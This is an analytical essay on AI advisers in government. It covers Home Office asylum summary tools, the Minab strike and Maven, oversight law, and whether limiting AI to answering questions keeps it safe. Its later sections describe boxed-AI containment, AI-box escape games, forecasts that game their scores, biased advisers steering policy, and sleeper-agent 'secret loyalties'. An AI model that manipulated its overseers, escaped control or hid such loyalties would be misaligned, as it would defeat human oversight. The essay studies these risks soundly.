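The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses two AI tools in asylum cases. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search is a chatbot that answers caseworkers' questions about a claimant's country by finding and summarising the department's policy notes. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, based on a six-month investigation by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, reports that both tools use OpenAI's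 GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

Both tools write new text, so they can leave things out. Suppose a man says on page 12 of his transcript that the police detained him twice, and on page 38 that the second arrest followed a warning to stop preaching. A summary might accurately report two detentions but omit the preaching, which could be the fact that makes him a refugee.

The Home Office tested the tools between May and December 2024. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares 334 cases where caseworkers had summaries with 95 where they did not. Caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes, or 32 per cent, faster. The policy tool saved 37 minutes a case. Reviewers found decisions of similar quality with and without each tool, and no caseworker interviewed about the summaries thought they had influenced a decision.

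The finding about quality offers limited reassurance because specialists read every summary before the caseworkers did and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore could not show what caseworkers do with a bad summary. The Home Office warned that the pilots were small and the offices unrepresentative, and it recommended a full evaluation after deployment. It also reported that 23 per cent of users, about six of the 26 who responded to the survey, were not fully confident in the summaries.

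All asylum decision-makers had the policy tool from July 2025, and the summary tool followed in April 2026. *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, a report by EIN, a network for immigration specialists, gives the results of later checks. Between April and July, Home Office experts checked 203 summaries and failed 22 per cent of them. They rechecked 56 and failed 30, or 15 per cent of the original sample. Open Rights Group estimates that the 203 were only 0.3 per cent of all summaries produced in those months. The Home Office has not published the total, so the group assumed about 70,000, based on the department's average caseload.

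The experts checked only 0.3 per cent of the summaries, but if they chose them at random, 203 are enough to estimate the failure rate to within about six percentage points, however many summaries exist. The checks still protected hardly anybody, because if 15 per cent of the 70,000 summaries were unfit for use, the experts identified only 30 of about 10,500.

The marking scheme may also miss the most important faults. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a form with a relevance score, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low score cannot make a summary fail. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. The live check is easier to pass in this respect, yet more summaries failed it. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the live check also fails summaries that do not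 help a caseworker get to know a case, which the pilot's specialists may not have judged.

The department says that people make the decisions. In *Asylum*, a written answer to MPs, the responsible minister, Alex Norris (2026), said that nobody could use the summary tool to decide a claim and that decision-makers had to read all the evidence. Quality checks covered whether they had done so. Norris added that the department logged caseworkers' questions and could audit them.

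This position is coherent if caseworkers do read everything, because a faulty summary would then cause little more than confusion. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved had been spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead. This objection goes a little too far, because people read faster when they already know the outline, and pilot users said the summaries refreshed their memory. But the pilot summaries gave no page references, because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search the whole transcript.

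The claimant is most likely to notice that the preaching is missing, but claimants do not see the summary, although they can correct the record of their interview. Norris said the department gave them no details of its processes or tools, and that the use of AI had not changed this. His successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that claimants "are not specifically told" about it.

MPs also had trouble finding out what was happening. On 28 April Norris gave two written answers that contradicted each other on whether the summary tool was operational. The tool had gone live on the 27th, so officials had probably drafted the answers on different days. Turley later confirmed that expert testing of the policy tool had stopped, although in April Norris had described it as continuing.

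If a refusal is wrong, the Home Office can say that the caseworker should have read the transcript, even though the caseworker did not choose the model, write its instructions or leave out the page references. This closely resembles Elish's crumple zone, except that the caseworker has the power to ignore the summary.

Claimants can often appeal to a judge, who can demand reasons and overturn the decision. In a case reported by The Law Platform, a senior judge found that key evidence behind the refusal of a Moroccan woman and her child did not exist, and suggested that the Home Office might have relied on something an AI had made up. If an official got that evidence from the department's own policy tool, the logs should show it. The appeal exposed the error because the judge could look for a specific document. If a refusal never mentions the preaching, the judge has nothing to look for unless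 the claimant or a lawyer raises it.

### Ministers who use chatbots unofficially

A campaign group can investigate a tool that a department has bought more easily than a minister's own chatbot. Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, said he often used Claude for an hour or two a day, although his ministry had told AlgorithmWatch that he didn't use any chatbot in his official capacity. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, Dorothee Bär, and the chancellor's office had missed its deadline to reply when the group published its findings.

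Wildberger and his ministry may both have told the truth. If official use means use on a government account, he could use a chatbot on his own phone every evening to organise his thoughts about digital policy, and it would not count. AlgorithmWatch thinks the subject of the conversation should decide whether the use is official, and finds it hard to see how thinking about digital policy is not part of his job. But ministers also try out ideas on their spouses, and nobody expects a record of those conversations. If every half-formed thought became public, ministers might stop using chatbots openly or stop asking awkward questions. The comparison with spouses is imperfect because a chatbot company may store the conversation. A foreign company could then have a fuller record of a minister's reasoning than the minister's parliament can get.

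Hosford (2026) reports in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* that Irish civil servants may use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers to members of parliament or journalists. This rule protects the explanation of a decision rather than the decision itself. A chatbot drafting such an answer could easily supply a plausible reason for a policy without any information about the actual one.

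### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

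American forces used Maven, a targeting system supplied by Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and proposes targets. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds, although many teams were working at once.

The Pentagon had not published the results of its inquiry by late November. Outsiders know about them mainly from Bloomberg, which cited officials involved in the review. Erfan (2026) summarises the findings in a partisan newsletter article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, saying that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed. The headline blames only AI, although reliance on it was one of four contributing causes.

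Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. If so, the system contributed to the strike, but it may not have malfunctioned. If Maven relied on an old database that still listed the building as military, a human planner with the same database would have made the same recommendation, unless he had spent an hour studying recent photographs and noticed a playground. The software would then have repeated a human mistake, and its speed would have removed the chance to catch it. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

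Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). In the database example, Palantir and the investigators would both be right. Anthropic's model Claude reportedly ran inside the system at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). His not knowing is plausible, since Claude was one component of another company's product. But it means that the people who know the model best do not know how the military used it, and the officers who do know cannot explain the model.

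In October the retired general David Petraeus said he also believed that a human had made the final decision, though this was his opinion and not a finding of the inquiry. Even if he is right, the officer who made that decision could have spent an hour on the target or approved it in seconds. The inquiry would have to establish what the officer saw on the screen, how old the images were, and whether anybody had time to ask for new ones.

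Some of the failure to explain was unrelated to software. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French account of the Bloomberg investigation, reports that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, but President Trump publicly blamed Iran.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight. The people overseeing a system it classes as high-risk must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and must tell people when the system helps to make a decision about them.

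The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that help authorities examine asylum claims. But the Act exempts some systems that only perform a preparatory task, and a company could argue that summarising a transcript is such a task. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as asylum. The Act does not cover military systems, and it does not bind the British Home Office.

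European data protection law gives people rights against significant decisions based solely on automated processing, so a decision can fall outside the rule if a human takes part in it. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this exception in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, which means that advice can count as a decision under this rule. Palmiotto's *When Is a Decision Automated?* (2024) examines how far data protection law and the AI Act can deal with such systems in migration and asylum.

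Under British law, it now matters whether a decision had any "meaningful human involvement". A caseworker who reads the whole file clearly provides it, but one who copies from a summary may not. The government's AI Playbook also calls for meaningful human control, but it is only guidance. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* reports that the Home Office has confirmed it did not follow the Playbook's principles.

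Three barristers concluded in Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) that aspects of the Home Office's use of these tools were likely to be unlawful, particularly where claimants did not know about it. They also identified a possible breach of data protection law if claimants could not correct a faulty summary. They were writing for a campaign group, and a court might disagree. The Home Office says its assessments show that it met its equality duties.

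In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires civilian agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight and appeals. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people. The memorandum exempts national security systems. A separate Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, but a system that proposes targets for officers to approve is not an autonomous weapon.

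Many of these duties depend on the software's official role in a decision. An advisory system can have great real authority and still officially count as preparatory, or as one input among several. The SCHUFA judgment is the exception, because the court looked at what the lender did with the score.

### Ben Green's case against human oversight

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks that such rules can do harm even when they apply. In a 2022 article he examined 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms, and found that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight because they follow bad advice and override good advice. He also found that the policies legitimise flawed tools. An agency that could not justify an algorithm by its performance record can adopt it by promising that a human will check it, and can blame the human when something goes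 wrong.

Green would make the agency prove that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

The evidence on people's ability to oversee advisory systems is more mixed than Green's argument suggests. West Point cadets rarely followed wrong advice about a picture they could check for themselves, and Israeli officers were reluctant to follow a targeting system at all. But a caseworker who has to find one omission in 50 pages has a harder check to make than the cadets did. Green could accept both results, since he wants agencies to test oversight in the setting where they plan to use it.

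Evidence from the Home Office offers some support for his view. Caseworkers can report faulty summaries to a special inbox. By Illingworth's account, it received seven reports in four months, although the department's own checks suggest that thousands of summaries may have been unfit for use. Caseworkers either missed the faults or noticed them and did not report them. When an MP asked how the department kept inaccurate summaries from reaching caseworkers, Norris began with the "Human in the Loop" principle, then described quality checks and feedback. He did not say that anybody would check the summaries before caseworkers used them, as specialists had in the pilot.

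It is harder to show that promises of oversight cause governments to adopt bad tools. A department with a long queue of cases might have adopted a program that saves 23 minutes on each one even without such a promise. Abolishing the duty to read the evidence would also leave claimants worse off, although Green does not propose that.

Institutions can also approve things too easily, which is a weakness in his remedy. Norris told MPs that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce, a body of specialists outside the Home Office, had reviewed and agreed the methods used to evaluate both tools. Those methods included removing the faulty summaries before the test.

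Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, shares Green's doubts about people who see only the end of the process. If a city sets its software to minimise the average delay at traffic lights, drivers in a quiet suburb may wait longer so that traffic on a busy road can move. An official who reviews the timings will find no malfunction, because the city's instruction already favoured the busy road. Santoro wants elected politicians to authorise such trade-offs and officials to write them into contracts with suppliers.

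Goodwin and Salem are more suspicious of contracts. American agencies generally have to publish a proposed regulation and invite comments, but they can use a purchase agreement that the public never sees to settle what an AI system may do. Goodwin and Salem want Congress to set the limits and agencies to turn them into published rules, as happened after a 2018 law restricted purchases from certain Chinese companies.

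## Does limiting an AI to answering questions limit its power?

Goodwin and Salem want published rules on what a government's AI may do. The simplest rule would let the AI answer questions and do nothing else. People who worried about very capable AI called such a system an oracle, and were discussing the idea long before ministers used chatbots. They hoped an oracle would let people use a superior intelligence without giving it any power.

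### The argument for an oracle

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI can do harm only if somebody or something acts.
2. An oracle only answers questions, so it affects the world only through people who act on its answers.
3. People can refuse to act on an answer.
4. An oracle is therefore safe enough to consult.

Its attraction is that nobody has to prove the oracle honest or well-meaning, because the people who read the answers provide the safety.

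In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), the Oxford researchers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways to control an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. These included isolating its computer, restricting the form of its answers and resetting it between questions. The researchers concluded that an oracle might be safer than an AI that can act freely, but could still be dangerous.

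Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a more hopeful case the same year. His example was Google Maps, which compares routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive the car. He thought a far more capable planning program could work the same way. It would calculate which action best served a stated goal, show the reasoning and the likely side effects, and leave the rest to the user. He called this a tool and distinguished it from an AI confined in a box, which, unlike Google Maps, might have goals of its own that the box keeps it from pursuing.

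In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a detailed design called Scientist AI. Companies train chatbots to imitate people and to win their approval, and Bengio's group fears both kinds of training can produce hidden goals. Their system would instead have one part that produces theories to explain the data and another that answers questions by averaging over the theories. Suppose three theories could explain an outbreak of illness, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and closing a certain well would end the outbreak with probability 0.9 under the first theory, 0.6 under the second and 0.1 under the third. The system would report a probability of 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.65 that closing the well would end the outbreak. Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to develop the design.

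Bengio and colleagues also want to use such a system as a guardrail. It would estimate the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was too high. That may be a good use, but a program that can block actions has a veto, which is more power than an adviser has.

### Harm without an order

For an AI that only answers questions to cause harm, someone almost always has to act on its answers. The exception is when a government department has come to rely on the AI for warnings. If it fails to mention that a dam is cracking, nobody acts, and people drown as a result.

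A larger problem with the premise that an oracle works only through people is that its answer can be a program. Suppose an official asks for software to run the payroll and gets 40,000 lines of code. At 500 lines an hour, reading it would take 80 hours, so she tests it for an afternoon and switches it on. From then on, the code pays people, or fails to pay them, without her involvement. She chose to run it without knowing everything it would do. A department could refuse to run any code it had not read, but it would lose much of the benefit of these systems.

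The people who act on an answer may also be different from the people who asked for it. If a finance minister publishes an AI's forecast that a bank will fail, depositors will queue to withdraw their money whether or not she believes it.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt gave a general mathematical treatment of such forecasts. A prediction is performative if using it changes the outcome. In one of their examples, a bank judges a borrower risky and charges a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

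A made-up crisis between two countries shows how much trouble this can cause. An AI publishes the probability of war. If the figure is below one half, diplomats keep talking and the true risk stays at 0.30. If it is one half or more, both armies mobilise and the true risk rises to 0.99. The developers score the AI by squared error. They count war as 1 and peace as 0, subtract the forecast, and square the result. If the forecast is *q* and the true risk is *r*, the expected error is

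*r*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *r*)*q*² = *r*(1 − *r*) + (*q* − *r*)².

The last term measures how wrong the forecast is, and it is zero when *q* equals *r*. The other term, *r*(1 − *r*), measures how unpredictable the outcome is. A forecaster normally cannot change this term, but here the forecaster can.

| Published risk of war | True risk after publication | Expected squared error | Wars in 100 such crises |
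|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 30 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 30 |
| 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 99 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 99 |

Forecasts of 0.30 and 0.99 are both correct in the sense that each matches the risk of war once people have read it. But the error is about twenty times smaller at 0.99, because a near-certain war is easy to predict. Even a badly wrong forecast of 0.60 scores better than the correct forecast of 0.30. Rewarding a system only for accuracy would therefore favor the forecast that brings war, even if the system had no goal of causing one, and an auditor would rate its record as excellent.

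Whether real training would have this effect depends on how the developers do it. If they try many versions of the system in live crises and keep the one with the best score, they will end up with one that forecasts 0.99. If they repeatedly retrain one system on past outcomes, as though its forecasts had not affected them, it will settle on the correct forecast on the same side of 0.5 as its first. If it first published 0.40, war would follow in 30 per cent of cases and retraining would move the forecast to 0.30. If it first published 0.60, retraining would move the forecast to 0.99. This kind of retraining does not favour war, but an arbitrary starting forecast determines how likely war is.

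Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable forecast under certain conditions, including that forecasts affect outcomes weakly enough. For example, if the true risk were 0.20 plus half the published figure, a system that first published 0.80 would then publish 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45, and would eventually settle at 0.40. The war example does not meet their condition because it contains a sudden jump.

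In the gentler case, where *r* = 0.20 + 0.5*q*, the formula gives an expected error of 0.20 + 0.10*q*, which is lowest when the forecast is zero. A system chosen purely for its score would therefore forecast no risk of war when the risk was 0.20. This false forecast would do some good, since the honest forecast of 0.40 would double the risk to 0.40. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues showed in 2023 that when forecasts influence outcomes, the forecast with the best expected score usually differs from what the forecaster believes.

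Few published forecasts could change the risk of war by 69 percentage points, and forecasts hardly affect most of what governments predict, such as the number of pensioners in 2040. The danger is greatest in bank runs, currency crises and military alerts, where people react to what they expect others to do.

Scientist AI would avoid part of the problem, because its designers want to train it to explain data rather than to earn rewards for the effects of its answers. It would still face a question with two correct answers, and the laws of probability don't determine which one it should give. The user could instead ask what the risk would be if the government published 0.30, and what it would be if the government published 0.99, and then make the choice herself. But only one of those futures will happen, so nobody can check the answer about the other.

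### Answers that nobody reads

Armstrong proposed a neater solution, the counterfactual oracle, and developed it with Xavier O'Rorke in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). After the oracle produces an answer, a random device hides it from all readers, perhaps one time in a hundred. A program later scores the hidden answers against what happened, while answers that people read earn no score. The oracle therefore can't raise its score by influencing its readers.

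In the war example, such an oracle would forecast the risk of war in a world where it had published no forecast. If that risk is 0.30, it reports 0.30, and publishing the figure does no damage.

Having an AI predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer works well for warnings. A mayor who asks how many people a flood will kill wants to know how many would die without a warning. If the forecast is 500 deaths and only five people die because the evacuation succeeds, the forecast was still the right thing to tell her. The method works badly when many people act on the answer at once. If drivers ask which road will be clear, the AI will name the road that would have been clear if nobody had been told, and the drivers will fill it.

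The scheme is also slow. Collecting 100 scored answers takes about 10,000 questions, which is far more than the number of crises a government faces. If a second system is forecasting the same war for another ministry, hiding the first oracle's answer does not ensure that the forecast goes unheard. Both answers would have to stay hidden, and if each has an independent one per cent chance of that, it happens about once in 10,000 questions.

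The most serious limit of scoring only unread answers is that it doesn't work for recommendations. If a minister asks which of several plans to adopt and nobody reads the answer, nobody carries out the recommended plan, so there is no result to score. For such questions, Armstrong and O'Rorke suggested an oracle that can only choose from a short list, which leaves little room for manipulation in the wording. This does much less to limit influence, because the options on a short list can be as consequential as "attack" and "wait."

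### Whether people can refuse

In the early 2000s, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played the role of a confined AI in five text-only games against people who had agreed to keep it confined. He talked three of them into letting it out. He has never published the conversations, and five volunteers in a game are poor evidence of how officials behave at work. The games also focus on brilliant persuasion, which an advisory system may not need to gain influence.

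An AI system that only answers questions can become hard to refuse just by being useful. An official who overrides a system with a good record has to explain herself if things go wrong, but if she follows it, she can say that anybody would have done the same. After a few years, the system may also summarise her correspondence, draft her replies and brief her on what other advisers think. If one of those advisers writes a memo warning against the system, she may read the system's summary of it. She can come to rely on the system without it ever arguing that she should trust it, because there is a case for following a better judge and real authority passes to whoever has the knowledge.

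One language model can advise thousands of officials at once, with the same fault in every conversation, while also helping them decide whom to believe. Ministers have always had untrustworthy human advisers, and democracies have mostly survived them, but each adviser could usually influence only a few people, who judged his motives for themselves.

Competition puts a government at a disadvantage if it doesn't simply follow its AI system's advice. Suppose two rival governments can each spend a week checking their system's advice or follow it immediately. If both check, each gets a result worth 3. If only one checks, it gets 1 and its faster rival gets 4. If neither checks, each gets 2. Whatever the other does, a government is better off not checking, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a broader claim along these lines from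 roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee. In roon's view, embracing AI has been the best predictor of success for organisations for decades, and whatever their original goals, they end up "giving more of oneself to it".

However, this conclusion depends on the numbers. If unchecked advice has a one in five chance of causing a mistake that lowers a government's payoff by 10, the expected payoff from not checking falls by 2 in every case. Checking is then the better choice whatever the rival does. This may well describe a nuclear crisis, where a week's delay could be the best outcome. Competition pushes governments to stop checking when mistakes are rare, or when they are common but nobody has noticed yet.

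Officials can lose any real choice when advice arrives faster than they can check it. If software recommends 40 responses an hour to a cyberattack and an official needs ten minutes to check each one, she can check only six. She can leave the other 34 until it is too late, approve them unread, or let the software carry them out, in which case the software is no longer an oracle.

### Why tools turn into agents

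The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen thinks AI tools that only answer questions will usually give way to agents, which can act for themselves. His essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that agents are worth more to their owners because they don't have to wait for a person to carry out each suggestion. They are also better at learning because they can choose what to look at next.

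The less obvious argument is that a program can learn faster if it chooses what to measure. To find a leak in a pipeline with 1,000 sections, a program that can choose where to measure the pressure can start in the middle, see which half has the leak, and halve the remaining stretch each time. It needs ten measurements. A program that gets measurements from random places may need hundreds. Branwen applies the same reasoning to choosing experiments, data and which calculations to run, so a company that wants the best adviser has a reason to build an agent even if it only wants advice.

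One reply is that a program can choose pressure measurements without having the power to do anything else. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that companies could get very high performance from many separate services, each with a limited task and budget, without a single agent that pursues long-term goals. Governments also deliberately accept some inefficiency. Many keep juries although they are slow, and democracies keep elections even when a rival country has a faster method.

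So far, the software industry has developed more as Branwen argued. Mowshowitz finds it odd to debate whether AI will get any decision-making power when Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is already making decisions in his own session. Six months after introducing a tool for reading and summarising, the FDA made agents available to all its staff. These cases show strong pressure to turn advisory tools into agents, and a government that wanted its AI only to answer questions would have to resist that pressure year after year. They don't show that such a government would fail, because hardly anyone in these cases was trying to resist. In proposing a guardrail, Bengio partly concedes Branwen's point, since he assumes that other people will build agents that need watching.

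### The adviser's honesty, values and owner

How much danger remains in an oracle depends on what sort of adviser it is.

An honest question-answering AI that shares the government's aims can still bring about what it predicts, or make the same mistake in every ministry at once. People may also lose understanding and control of their own affairs without being deceived. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within twenty years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science. Honesty also protects the person asking more than it protects anyone else, so a president who wants to stay in office illegally would find an honest and obedient AI adviser very useful.

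An adviser with mistaken values can shift policy without saying anything false. For example, an adviser with a slight bias towards central control might advise ten departments on two close decisions each. Every time, it truthfully reports that the options are about equally good and recommends the more centralised one. No department has reason to be suspicious, because an unbiased adviser would have a one in four chance of recommending centralisation both times. The chance of it doing so in all twenty decisions is about one in a million. Someone who compared the records of all ten departments would notice the pattern, but each minister has the right to refuse only the two recommendations made to her own department.

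An adviser that serves its maker is worse, because its maker may design it to pass inspection. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) calls this a secret loyalty. The system appears to put the law and the public first while it advances the interests of a small group. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI companies are the most likely source, because a chief executive whose engineers were mostly AI systems could order those systems to build the loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation would then build it into the one after. Researchers have already made small "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. The full scenario would require AI far more capable than any that existed in 2025.

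Limiting an AI to answering questions would help a lot. Forethought argues that even dictators have always needed soldiers and civil servants who were willing to obey, and that AI could replace them. An oracle, which only answers questions, can't replace a soldier. But Forethought also describes a route to power that needs little more than advice. A head of state or a company's leaders could keep the best system to themselves and use it to plan political strategy, write propaganda and find weak points in the constitution. An oracle could do much of this, and the person using it would willingly act on its answers.

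### What refusing advice would cost

This section has so far compared an oracle with perfect safety, but governments without AI advice also make terrible mistakes, and a better adviser might prevent some of them. A country with a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic war each year has a 39 per cent chance of one over fifty years. If good strategic advice reduced the yearly risk to 0.8 per cent, the fifty-year risk would fall to 33 per cent. No other policy is likely to save so many lives for so little money. The advice is worth having as long as the adviser itself adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk, but nobody knows how to measure either the risk it removes or the risk it adds.

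AI advisers have some practical advantages over human ones. An official can ask the same question a hundred times, changing one fact each time, to see whether the recommendation changes. Few human strategists would tolerate this. The official can also save the answers and have a better system grade them in ten years. An oracle, meaning an AI that only answers questions, could advise on large questions of strategy, because an adviser in that role can be slow and expensive and work only with text.

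Governments also take a risk if they avoid these systems while companies and lobbyists use them, because officials will find it harder to supervise people who are better advised than they are. Governments may then adopt AI in a hurry during an emergency, without having learned its faults on smaller problems. But the benefits of using AI may be smaller than enthusiasts expect. Good forecasters have struggled for years to get governments to listen, and a minister who ignores their accurate forecasts can also ignore accurate forecasts from AI.

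Some people go further and argue that keeping human control would be unreasonable, and perhaps immoral, once AI had clearly proved better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). They compare AI to self-driving cars, which they say people should prefer once statistics show that the cars are safer. This comparison has the same weakness as Altman's with chess, because a government choosing between war and a humiliating treaty has no such statistics.

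### The dispute of November 2026

In October 2026, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser, told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry had largely accepted, in a "silent consensus", that machines would take increasing control of governments and companies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people shared an intuition that this was inevitable, not a belief that it was good, and urged his listeners to reject the consensus. Ball published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), on OpenAI's website on 18 November, with a note that the views were his own.

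A week earlier, Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, had quoted an unnamed employee of a large AI company who fitted Ball's description. He disliked the idea of rule by a benevolent AI, but could "not see any other option for where humanity will go" after superintelligence. One employee's view is little evidence of how many others agree. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover.

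Two leading executives then spoke against the idea without naming Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea" at a New York Times conference and said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote on X that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

Mills reported for Axios on 25 November that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited past remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An old company slide that came out in a lawsuit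 described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control and that it trained Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei disputed Axios's report the same day, but Axios stood by it. He wrote that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes AI that governs society but often favours AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thought it might make sense to slow or stop some uses, including AI that builds more powerful AI without enough supervision. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different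 in their products".

The two sides are hard to tell apart on the main question. Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* quotes Amodei calling government by AI a "terrible idea", the same words Altman had used. All three companies sell systems that do more and more without supervision, and each has a commercial reason to sound like the one that will keep people in charge.

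Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is sensible, but it leaves out advice. If a president adopts a policy that an AI system recommends because she can't come up with a better one, the system has neither governed nor completed a task. Altman described this case in 2025, and a ban on government by AI would permit it.

Critics raised other objections to Amodei's answer. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argued that nobody had voted for the attempt to build machines that replace people, so a promise to govern them democratically came late. Williams thought that support for a handover was a reasonable inference from Amodei's own writing and more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. That writing includes a 2024 essay in which Amodei imagined, as one possibility rather than a plan, an economy where AI systems distribute resources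 according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. Mowshowitz, who has followed Amodei's public statements closely, found Amodei's denial consistent with them.

Mowshowitz complains that none of the companies has a workable alternative. Jan Leike of Anthropic has disowned the consensus that Ball described. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants people to stay in control by using well-behaved AI systems to monitor the others and keep ahead of them. Barak admits that this would require a limit on the speed of progress, and doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz concludes that not building superintelligent AI is the only plan that avoids a handover without being at least as bad as one. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, wants governments to take the more modest step of requiring AI companies to report how much of their own research and development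 they have already automated.

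## What keeps an adviser subordinate

Altman, Amodei and Wang all say that people should stay in charge. A minister with an AI adviser is already legally in charge, because she can refuse any recommendation. But that right gives her little control if she can't tell which recommendations to refuse, has nobody else to ask, and can't switch the adviser off without halting her ministry.

An adviser is subordinate when the person who decides can, in practice, question it, replace it and do without it. Suppose an energy ministry uses a program to schedule repairs at power stations. Two engineers can change an assumption and see whether the schedule changes. Another supplier could take over within a month, and the engineers could produce a cruder schedule by hand in two days. This program is subordinate even if the ministry adopts every schedule it produces. If the engineers retire and the ministry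 doesn't replace them, the minister keeps the same legal rights and gets the same schedules, but she loses most of her control.

A government may be able to question an adviser's work and still depend on the adviser. The Air Force could question RAND's studies, but it accepted RAND's terms rather than lose it. An adviser can also be subordinate to one person and powerful over everyone else. Enthoven's office had power over the generals, but they never complained that it disobeyed McNamara.

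### Enthoven's rules

Enthoven described analysis as the servant of judgment. He didn't think questions about military forces had a best answer, and he aimed to help the secretary avoid disaster and gross waste. When nobody knew an important number, his office often did the calculation three times, using the lowest plausible value, the highest and the most likely. If all three gave the same answer, the secretary could stop worrying about that number. If they didn't, he had to use his own judgment or pay for protection in case things turned out badly. For example, the United States kept missiles in submarines and underground silos partly in case a Soviet attack caught its bombers on the ground.

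This procedure tests only the numbers somebody thinks to vary. In the example of supplying troops overseas, an analyst could vary every cost and speed without asking whether day 30 was the right day to measure.

Enthoven also wanted the secretary to see several alternatives with their costs. His office estimated the cost of the forces the Joint Chiefs proposed, worked out which forces the comptroller's budgets would buy, and added options in between. In 1968 the chiefs agreed on a force that would have cost $110 billion. The year before, the department had asked Congress for close to $80 billion, and Congress had cut that request.

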